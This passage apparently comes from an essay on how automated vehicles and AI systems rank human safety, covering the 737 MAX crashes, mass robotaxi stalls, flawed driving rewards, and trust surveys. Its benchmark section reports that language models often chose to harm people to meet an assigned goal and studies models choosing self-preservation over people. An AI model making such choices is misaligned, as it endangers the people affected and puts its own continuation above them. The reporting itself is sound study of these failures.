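Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The car worked as designed, but the design was inadequate for the situation. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA, the US road safety agency, used the same term for driverless cars that cannot cope with emergency scenes (Carrier Management, 2026). NHTSA's summary of his letter, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, describes vehicles that drove straight into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. In November, California ordered Waymo's robotaxis off its freeways after encounters with construction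 zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the US, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

### The Boeing 737 MAX and its single sensor

The Cruise software had several sensors but combined their signals badly. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a protective function relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the function caused two airliners to crash, one on land and one at sea.

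The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the wing meets the oncoming air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack), the engine housings produce extra lift that tends to raise the nose. This can bring the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract the effect. If the angle of attack rose above a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

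MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on any flight. It could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. When the pilots corrected the movement with the switches on their control columns, MCAS waited five seconds and began again if the sensor reading was still high. An earlier version could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees, and acted only if a second kind of sensor also detected a high load on the aircraft. Boeing removed that requirement and raised the limit when it extended MCAS to lower speeds.

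On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee concluded that a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting this until he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

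On 10 March 2019, soon after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa, the reading from its left sensor jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The crew switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. After they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. Ethiopian investigators attributed the false reading to an electrical fault, while American investigators thought a bird had probably struck the sensor.

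Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation of MCAS and stop it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that the company's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off at the same time. The assumption had some basis, because the crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had dealt with the same fault and landed safely, but they had a third pilot helping them in the cockpit. Boeing's manuals for pilots had also not described MCAS.

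Giving life priority over every other goal would not have changed what MCAS did, because it had no competing goal. If the angle of attack had really been 75 degrees, pushing the nose down would have been the right way to save everyone on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020 with new software. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. A disagreement shows that a sensor is wrong but not which one, so switching off is the cautious choice. MCAS also acts only once each time the angle rises, and it cannot move the tail further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column.

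The new version will do less damage when it acts by mistake, but it will sometimes be unavailable when an aircraft needs it. The developers of Auto GCAS made the same tradeoff for fighter jets.

### Robotaxis that stopped together

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car that is uncertain whether to go requests confirmation from a remote employee and waits for an answer. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came faster than the staff could answer them.

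A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests from cars a minute and 25 arrive. The queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last one will wait 15 minutes. Each waiting car may be blocking a junction and slowing the traffic around it.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that it had counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. The requests rose sharply at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which appears to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.

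According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a street that firefighters needed to reach a burning building, and a dispatcher who rang Waymo's emergency line was still on hold ten minutes later. Dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to that line, on a day when they received about 40% more emergency calls than usual. One public transport vehicle was stuck for 41 minutes.

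The city found 42 reports of incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its staff had more urgent things to do than write reports, so the true number was probably higher. But the city warns that its records cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

For each individual car, waiting was a reasonable way to avoid a collision. No car's calculation included the patient waiting for the ambulance, because the patient was several streets away and the danger came from delay. A strict priority for life that counted only people near the car would have made matters worse, because it would have kept each car waiting for even the smallest reduction in collision risk.

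Counting distant people could reverse the decision. Suppose waiting another minute at a dark junction avoids a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal collision. If the car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of holding up an ambulance, and a minute's delay raises the patient's chance of dying by five percentage points, waiting creates a five-in-a-million risk of death. A controller that put life first and counted the risk to the patient would drive on. That risk is difficult to estimate from one car, but the operator can see the whole fleet and hears from the emergency services.

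In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Clearing such a jam requires moving certain cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each vehicle as independent. Smith has argued for four years that the engineering definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard for what qualifies. In his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably has a lower level of automation than its maker says.

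Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as having no power so that cars there ask for less help. San Francisco has asked regulators to go further by requiring companies to have emergency plans that grow with fleet size and to rehearse them with local agencies.

Better handling of unlit traffic lights will not always prevent many driverless cars from stopping at once. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026. In its letter later that month, NHTSA also described driverless cars that had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and called the interference a clear pattern.

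An even more abrupt stop had happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis began to halt on the roads at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who put the number at 100 or more. AP described passengers stranded in fast-moving traffic. One saw an on-screen message promising help within five minutes, but nobody came and the passenger eventually got out alone. Police reported no injuries, although Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped cars from behind.

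It is less clear whether these cars stopped as designed. Police suspected a system failure. An unnamed industry insider thought a safety self-check had probably stopped the cars by design, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), but in early September Baidu had still not disclosed the cause. If the insider is right, the rule "stop when something is wrong" exposed passengers to a new danger because it applied the same way in an expressway lane as on a quiet street. A controller that compared the risk of stopping with the risk of driving slowly to the roadside might have done better, if the fault had left it able to steer.

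China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars after the outage, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). In July, San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that authorisation had resumed. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mainly in the suburbs.

### Rewards that make crashing too cheap

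Driving software trained by reinforcement learning gets its priorities from the reward used in training, so there is no written ranking for an inspector to read. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight simple checks for mistakes in such rewards. They applied the checks to rewards from published research and found flaws in nearly all of them.

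One of the checks asks how often a car could crash before the reward favoured staying parked. Suppose a completed trip earns S points, a crash costs C points and a parked car earns nothing. If p is the probability of a crash, driving has an expected score of

(1 − p) × S − p × C

This is zero when

p = S / (S + C)

Suppose driving software earns 100 points for each one-kilometre trip it completes and loses 1,000 for a crash. It scores more by driving than by staying parked as long as it crashes on fewer than 1 in 11 trips. A car that crashed once every 12 kilometres would therefore outscore one that never left the kerb. Even a penalty ten times as large as the reward is too small to rule out a car that almost nobody would get into.

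By the same formula, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 100 million points to make driving worthwhile only when the software crashes less than once in a million kilometres. Designers have a practical reason to avoid such a large penalty. The software crashes constantly early in training, and a huge penalty can teach it that the best policy is never to move.

The check also shows why the size of a penalty means little by itself. Li and Okhrin deduct 15 points for hitting a pedestrian, but whether that is a lot depends on how many points their software can earn by driving on.

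A reward can make crashing score higher than waiting. Suppose a car loses one point for every second of delay and 100 points for a crash, which ends the trip. If a parked lorry will block the car for three minutes, waiting loses 180 points and driving into the lorry loses only 100. An engineer can find this error on paper before training begins, by checking whether the reward ranks a crash, a wait and a successful trip in the right order.

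Later research suggests the problem has persisted. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that designers pay too little attention to the reward and still have trouble combining conflicting goals. It adds that a suitable reward depends on the region, weather and road type, and that similar limitations affect the objectives of conventional planners. A controller that doesn't use learning could therefore also contain a badly chosen weight that no one has noticed.

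If safety ranked strictly above every other goal, no gain in speed or comfort could justify a higher risk of crashing, but the best choice would then be to leave the car parked. The practical remedy is to openly choose a limit on the crash rate, as in constrained reinforcement learning.

### Language models that must choose between people and a goal

Language models read and write text, and do not normally steer vehicles. But Ortiz and colleagues used a related kind of model to choose landing sites for drones, and other designers may give such models similar decisions. Researchers have begun to test whether language models put people first when doing so conflicts with an assigned task or with the model's own survival.

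*ConflictBench* (2026) uses interactive scenes that develop step by step. In one, the model plays a machine that is sacrificing itself to protect a city. Its memories break up, and a virus tells it that humans are worthless and that it can still save itself. The model must then carry on or abort, and in the printed example it carries on.

*ManagerBench* (2025) casts the model as a manager who must choose between an option that achieves the assigned goal but harms people and one that keeps people safe but gives up some or all of the goal. A control set poses the same kind of choice, but the harm is trivial because it affects only objects. It identifies models that avoid anything that looks harmful, which would otherwise score well. Many of the leading models of 2025 often chose to harm people, while others avoided harming people but also refused to damage objects. The models judged how harmful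 the options were much as people did, so the fault lay mainly in how they weighed harm against the goal.

PacifAIst, which Manuel Herrador published in August 2025, tests eight models on 700 scenarios, including some in which a model can protect people only at the cost of its own operation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the option that favoured people about 90% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 79%. Both companies have since released much stronger models, so these results are for an earlier generation. In a version with free-form answers, which *ConflictBench* reproduces, an answer gets a point only if it explicitly puts human safety above the AI's survival, so a model that refuses to choose gets nothing. This rule suits emergencies, because a vehicle that makes no decision continues on its path.

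These results are weak evidence of how a vehicle would behave in an emergency. The scenarios state who is in danger and what each option will do, so they don't test the steps that failed in the Cruise car and the 737 MAX. They also give the model time to think, and a model that writes the right answer may act differently when it controls something. An ordinary planner would also not try to preserve itself unless its designers gave the vehicle's condition too much weight.

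The tests are more relevant to systems in which a language model sets the goals for other software. For example, a model that manages a fleet might have to decide whether to suspend the service during a power cut, which would mean missing its target for completed trips. *ManagerBench* tests almost the same kind of decision.

A system that strictly ranked human safety first would solve both halves of *ManagerBench*. When people could be hurt, it would always choose the safe option. In the control set, the two options would tie on human safety, so it would choose based on the assigned goal. Exact ties are possible here, unlike on the road, because the scenarios can rule out any danger to people.

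## Why passengers have to trust the controller, and what could justify it

A passenger who sees a pedestrian step in front of the shuttle may have only a second before the collision, barely enough time to understand what is happening. The passenger cannot see the risk figures behind the controller's decisions and has no brake or steering wheel to correct a bad one. Passengers therefore have to decide whether to trust the controller when they board, which means relying on it without being able to check or correct it in time.

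Science Focus' *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?* contrasts the fraction of a second a bus driver has to react with the hours engineers spend in an office deciding how software will react. It predicts that courts will hold the engineers fully responsible, since they cannot plead panic or instinct.

A passenger has to trust both the controller's competence and its priorities. Competence means detecting the pedestrian, predicting where they will go and carrying out the chosen manoeuvre. Priorities determine whom or what the controller protects when it can't protect everyone. Good evidence that a controller is competent is little evidence that its priorities are right, and vice versa. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman under it showed a failure of competence, whereas the Mercedes-Benz manager's remark about saving the occupant raised doubts about priorities.

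### Approving of a car and wanting to ride in it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), published in Science in 2016, is the best-known research on trust in a controller's priorities. It reports six online studies with 1,928 people in the United States, who were each paid 25 cents. Most of the scenarios involved a car that could save pedestrians only by killing its own passenger.

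| Study | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save just one pedestrian? | 23% approved; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, if a relative is riding with you? | Median of 50 out of 100 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
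| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points between types of car? | The car that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for buying |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Would you buy a car if the government required it to minimise deaths? | Median likelihood of 21 out of 100, against 59 without the requirement |

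People approved of cars that minimise deaths and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their own passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person gains by choosing a protective car, while everyone would be safer if nobody did. A government could require all cars to minimise deaths, but the researchers' Study 6 suggests that many people would then not buy one.

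Requiring automated cars to sacrifice passengers could cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose the cars would prevent 900 road deaths a year in some country, and the requirement would prevent five more each year. If the requirement delayed the cars' adoption by one year, it would take 180 years to make up for the delay.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The participants did not represent the US population, and they were judging a product that nobody could yet buy. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that their figures reflect early public feeling about a new issue and may not last. Someone who hails a robotaxi also makes a smaller commitment than someone who buys a family car.

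### Later studies and their criticisms

The reluctance to buy depends partly on who is in the car. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) revisits the same data and reports that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimises deaths. Average car occupancy is well below 1.5, so most cars carry only one person.

Other experiments found more willingness to put passengers at risk. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, 848 people chose whether to sacrifice one passenger or one pedestrian, and only about a quarter sacrificed the pedestrian. That seems to contradict Study 2, in which few people approved of sacrificing the passenger for a single pedestrian. The difference may be partly because people in the later experiment had to make the choice themselves, while those in Study 2 were asked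 whether they approved of it. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, people judged self-driving cars much the same from the viewpoint of an occupant, a pedestrian or an observer. They found swerving to spare pedestrians more acceptable when there were more of them.

A more basic criticism is that these scenarios make death certain. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledged this, and *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* argues that experiments have mostly ignored the risk of injury even though it strongly affects what people choose. In a representative German survey, Krügel used interactive pictures of ordinary traffic to ask people how an automated car should drive. Participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users, which suggests that the social dilemma may be weaker when nobody is certain to die.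 Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, found similar preferences among nearly 11,000 people in eight countries. Most considered both the likelihood and severity of a crash.

This is encouraging for a controller that shares out small risks. A passenger might refuse a car programmed to kill them in some circumstances, yet accept one that moves 20 centimetres away from a cyclist, even if that very slightly increases their own risk.

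Some researchers doubt that designers should use such surveys. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* questions whether a car could make the distinctions that many dilemmas assume, such as between a young girl and an old lady. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* warns that the debate creates problematic expectations of what the cars can do. It describes the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected millions of decisions and found a strong preference across cultures for sparing the young. German law bans weighing people by personal characteristics, so a controller there cannot legally act on that preference. Researchers have also begun to replace written scenarios with virtual reality, which *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* considers a possible way to make the answers more realistic, although participants still know that nobody will be hurt.

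### A preference for braking in lane

Real controllers have to act on probabilities, and sometimes they cannot estimate them. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) tested how 1,638 people judge a car facing this uncertainty. In their first experiment, a pedestrian appeared in front of a car that could brake in its lane or brake and swerve towards a bystander on the pavement. The stated chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%, and the chance of hitting the bystander was 50% or unknown.

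Meder and colleagues conclude that people regard an emergency stop in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise the expected loss. Preferences varied considerably with the stated probabilities, but less when the risk to the bystander was unknown. In *To crash or swerve?* (2018), the Society for Risk Analysis reports that more than 85% of participants preferred to stay in the lane, and about 70% did so when the car could not estimate the danger to the bystander. Staying was still more acceptable when both collisions were equally likely.

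In the second experiment, people judged the car after learning the outcome. If the car had swerved without hitting anyone, about 40% preferred swerving, but if it had hit someone, fewer than 20% did. The outcome did not affect their judgment of a car that had stayed in its lane.

These findings are a problem for a controller that puts life first by minimising total risk. In the shuttle emergency, it crosses the centre line because crossing carries half the total risk of braking in lane. If the shuttle then hits the approaching car, as it would in one case out of 50, many people may conclude that it should never have crossed, even though the decision was sound on the information available.

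Always braking in lane would be easier to predict and explain, and it requires no estimate of what might happen elsewhere, but it can injure more people. If braking in lane has an 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian and swerving has a 50% chance of hitting the bystander, a car that always stayed in its lane would cause 30 more collisions in every 100 such emergencies than one that swerved. A designer could make braking in lane the default and allow a swerve only when it is safer by more than the likely error in the estimates.

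### Riders and people who have never ridden

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 71% expected to feel little or no comfort as passengers in a driverless car, 16% said somewhat comfortable, and only 7% said extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports on a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March. About 25% said they would feel somewhat or very comfortable riding alone in an automated vehicle, which is close to Pew's total for people who would be at least somewhat comfortable. Both surveys found a large gap in comfort between people who had ridden in a driverless car and those who hadn't.

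| Survey and answer | All adults | Have ridden | Have never ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop: extremely or very comfortable riding | 7% | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala: somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 25% | 72% | 21% |

Riding probably reassures people, but the gap overstates the effect because people who already felt comfortable were more likely to try it. Riders also differ in other ways, including age. Among adults aged 25 to 44, 12.8% had ridden, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. A fairer test would offer free rides to a random half of a group and compare the halves.

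An uneventful ride also gives a passenger little reason to trust the controller in an emergency. It shows that the vehicle can stop at lights and keep its lane, but not how the controller would act in the last second before a collision. Passengers may still come away more confident about that.

Living near a robotaxi service has not been enough to make most people trust it. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 people surveyed in Los Angeles County between February and May 2026 had recently used a robotaxi service, and most doubted that the cars were safe. Understanding the technology doesn't seem to be enough either. Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* reports that the share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% to 58% in two years, while a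 confidence index stayed at 39 out of 100.

Small changes between surveys are hard to interpret. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 13% of US drivers surveyed by the motoring organisation AAA would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier, while six in ten were afraid to. Kelley Blue Book puts the sample at 888 and the margin of error at 4.4 percentage points, so the rise could be chance. Reports can also change a finding's wording. Kelley Blue Book quotes AAA's finding that 53% would not choose to ride in a robotaxi, whereas Carsifu's *Americans don't trust self-driving cars, says US survey* (2025) describes the same 53% as refusing to ride in any self-driving vehicle.

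YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Most Londoners are uncomfortable too, but YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that they tend to expect the cars to eventually become as safe as human-driven ones. Their unease may therefore be a judgment about the present evidence, and better evidence could change it.

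### Aircraft without pilots

People have long resisted the idea of flying without a pilot. In a 2017 survey by the bank UBS, 54% of passengers said they would refuse to board a remote-controlled plane (Nusca, 2017). In *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025), researchers at Kingston University London surveyed 312 people and found that only 23% were willing to fly on a pilotless passenger aircraft. Asked to assume that these aircraft had a better safety record than human-flown ones, 47% said they would be likely to fly on them and another 31% said highly likely.

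The researchers recruited mostly online, and 93% of the sample was aged 18 to 34, so the percentages do not describe air travellers in general. The change between the two answers is more informative. Many people who would not board today would board if they could see the right record.

The researchers also questioned 15 professional pilots. Of these, 93% agreed that automation makes flying safer, but 80% opposed removing human pilots entirely, citing human adaptability in emergencies. These answers are compatible, because automation may prevent many routine errors and still be worse than a pilot at handling a fault its designers didn't anticipate.

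### What a fleet's crash record can show

A large fleet can provide strong evidence of average safety. Suppose human drivers in a city have four injury crashes per million miles, and a robotaxi fleet has had one per million over 100 million miles there. The fleet has had 100 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 400. Chance could not plausibly explain that difference, provided the human figure comes from the same kinds of road, weather and time of day.

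Suppose one type of emergency, such as a person lying under the car after a collision, occurs once in 10 million miles, so the fleet has met it ten times. If the controller had failed every time and each failure had injured someone, those ten crashes would be among the 100, and the fleet would still have a quarter of the human rate. The controller could therefore fail every time in a rare emergency even though the fleet's average is excellent.

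Deaths are so rare that even the average is hard to establish. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. If the company substantially changed the controller during that time, the earlier miles would be weaker evidence.

Crash rates also leave out some harm. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance during a power cut may add to a patient's danger without hitting anyone. Because the controller seldom has to choose between people and something else, we can learn very little about its priorities from the crash rate.

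### The arithmetic of rare successes

For an emergency system, the relevant record is the number of emergencies it has handled. If it fails with probability f each time, and the emergencies are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a perfect record.

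| Successes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer for more than about 30 successes. One failure among 3,000 emergencies would raise the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%.

Daleo counted only one emergency use of Garmin's Autoland, and one landing is too little evidence to rule out a failure rate of 90%. The true rate is almost certainly far lower, but that confidence comes from the tests done before regulators certified the system. Waiting for evidence from real emergencies would take too long. At one use in the six and a half years since certification, 100 uses would take about 650 years, though a growing fleet would shorten that.

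Pilotless technology has not yet reached the airliner target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, according to *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft*. Proving that rate from flight experience alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to fly that many hours. Passengers who would board only after seeing a safety record may therefore have to accept a record of average safety, plus other kinds of evidence about emergencies.

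### Simulation

Simulation can supply the missing emergencies. A computer can simulate pedestrians stepping out in front of the shuttle 3,000 times overnight, with different speeds, distances and weather. If the controller passes every test, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, but only for emergencies like the simulated ones.

The simulator may leave out conditions that cause real failures. Suppose 5% of real emergencies contain something the simulator cannot represent, such as a person hidden under the vehicle, and the controller fails in half of those. Its real failure rate is then at least 2.5%, or 25 times the bound from the simulation. Three million more simulated tests would not reveal these failures.

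Engineers can reduce this gap by recreating real accidents and near misses in the simulator and checking that the results match what happened. They can then test braking and detection on a closed track with dummies. Neither method covers an emergency that nobody has thought of or recorded.

### Outside audits and published priorities

A passenger cannot evaluate such evidence and has to rely on someone who can. Ardary (2026) reports in *Poll* that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. Batur and Pendyala describe a survey in which three in four Americans wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI.

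Germany's Road Traffic Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, gives outsiders some of the powers they need. The manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment and show the Federal Motor Transport Authority how it did so. The authority can collect operating data from the vehicle's keeper, and may pass non-personal data to universities for accident research. It can also withdraw an operating permit with immediate effect, even if the company contests the decision, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to find faults before the authority does.

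Auditors need far fewer tests to check a controller's priorities than to check its competence. In the shuttle emergency, an auditor could raise the expected damage from crossing the centre line from 800 to 80,000 euros and leave every risk to people unchanged. A controller that puts life strictly first would still cross. One that did anything else would be trading safety for property, valuing the avoidance of a serious injury at less than about 6.7 million euros. The auditor could also swap the risks to the passengers and the pedestrian to see whether the controller favours the people on board. A controller with written rules should respond consistently to such tests, but one that has learned its behaviour needs many more of them because it may respond differently when a small detail changes.

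Companies could also publish their priorities as a list of example emergencies, with the manoeuvre the controller would choose in each. Passengers could then object before an accident, and auditors could compare the list with the vehicle's behaviour. A general promise to put human life first would give passengers very little information, since it doesn't specify which people the controller protects.

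The Science Focus article describes a proposal by its author and the researcher Anders Sandberg to let passengers choose, at the start of each journey, whether the car should aim for the best result or follow a rule against deliberately harming one person to save others. This respects the passenger's conscience but gives pedestrians no say. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks one version would be to blame for the harm it does. In Germany, a setting that put occupants first would conflict with the rule against ranking their lives above those of people outside the car.

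### Explanations after the event

An explanation comes too late for the people in the accident, but it can help future passengers decide whether to ride. The German Act requires the vehicle's keeper to store data after accidents, near misses, unplanned swerves and interventions by the remote supervisor. The data include position, speed, acceleration, weather, software version and any commands from outside. Injured people can demand the data they need to pursue a claim.

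These records can show that the shuttle crossed the centre line at 40 km/h, but they may not show why. The Act's list does not include the manoeuvres that the controller rejected, the risk it assigned to each, or how it classified the pedestrian. Without this information, an investigator cannot easily tell whether the controller failed to detect someone or detected them and gave them too little weight. A detection failure calls for better sensors or software, while a weighting error calls for a different ranking.

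The record has to come from the moment of the decision. Meder and colleagues found that people judge a swerve by its outcome, so a company has an incentive to tell a reassuring story after a bad outcome and say nothing after a lucky one. Publishing the stored risk figures for near misses as well as crashes would make that harder.

### The power to stop the vehicle

Three in four Americans want to be able to take manual control of an automated vehicle if something goes wrong, according to Batur and Pendyala. Riding in one makes people more comfortable, but those who have done so want manual control about as much as those who have not.

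German law gives occupants of a driverless vehicle less power than it gives a driver, who must be able to override the automation manually at any time. Under section 1e(2) no. 8 of the Road Traffic Act, occupants can deactivate a driverless vehicle at any time, after which it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Passengers can therefore end the journey, but the controller still chooses where and how the vehicle stops. The remote supervisor must then contact the occupants immediately.

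This suits emergencies that develop over minutes, such as when a passenger smells smoke, falls ill or sees that the shuttle is heading for a flooded street that its sensors have misclassified as merely wet. In the last second before a collision the power is almost useless, and it could do harm if a press made the controller abandon an evasive manoeuvre. The Act does not specify how the controller should treat a press at that moment. In the safest design, the controller would probably finish the manoeuvre before stopping.

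Frightened passengers will also press the button when nothing is wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 uses, ten respond to a danger the controller has missed, and in each of those stopping removes a 10% risk of serious injury. The button prevents one serious injury. If each of the other 990 unnecessary stops carries a 0.05% risk of serious injury, together they cause about half an injury, and the button does more good than harm. If the vehicle often stops in fast traffic and the risk is 0.5%, they cause about five. The button breaks even at a risk of about 0.1% per stop, so its value depends mainly on how well the controller chooses where to stop.

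The button can also reassure passengers. Some people may board only because it exists, and if the vehicle is safer than their own driving, the button could prevent injuries even if they never press it. But a manual steering wheel for untrained passengers would be much harder to justify, because a wrong turn in an emergency can cause a collision that the controller would have avoided.

### Too little trust and too much

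Refusing to trust a good controller increases the risk of serious injury. Suppose a robotaxi seriously injures someone once in 50 million miles and a human driver does so once in 10 million. Someone who drives 5,000 miles a year instead of taking the robotaxi adds about 1 in 2,500 to the yearly chance of a serious injury.

Excessive trust is harder to notice, because nothing goes wrong until the controller reaches its limits. *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine does without checking it. The research also found that people who supervise automation can lose track of the situation and lose their skills. In cars with a driver on call, German law allows the driver to look away from the road but requires them to take over at once when the car signals them to, or when circumstances make the need obvious.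 A driver who has seen the system work many times may be slow to notice those circumstances.

People outside the vehicle can also trust it too much. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, roughly one in five Americans said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one, and people who had ridden in a self-driving car were about three times as likely to say so. Their confidence may be justified when the car has plenty of room to stop. But no controller can stop a bus in time if a pedestrian, trusting it because it has no driver, steps out within its stopping distance.
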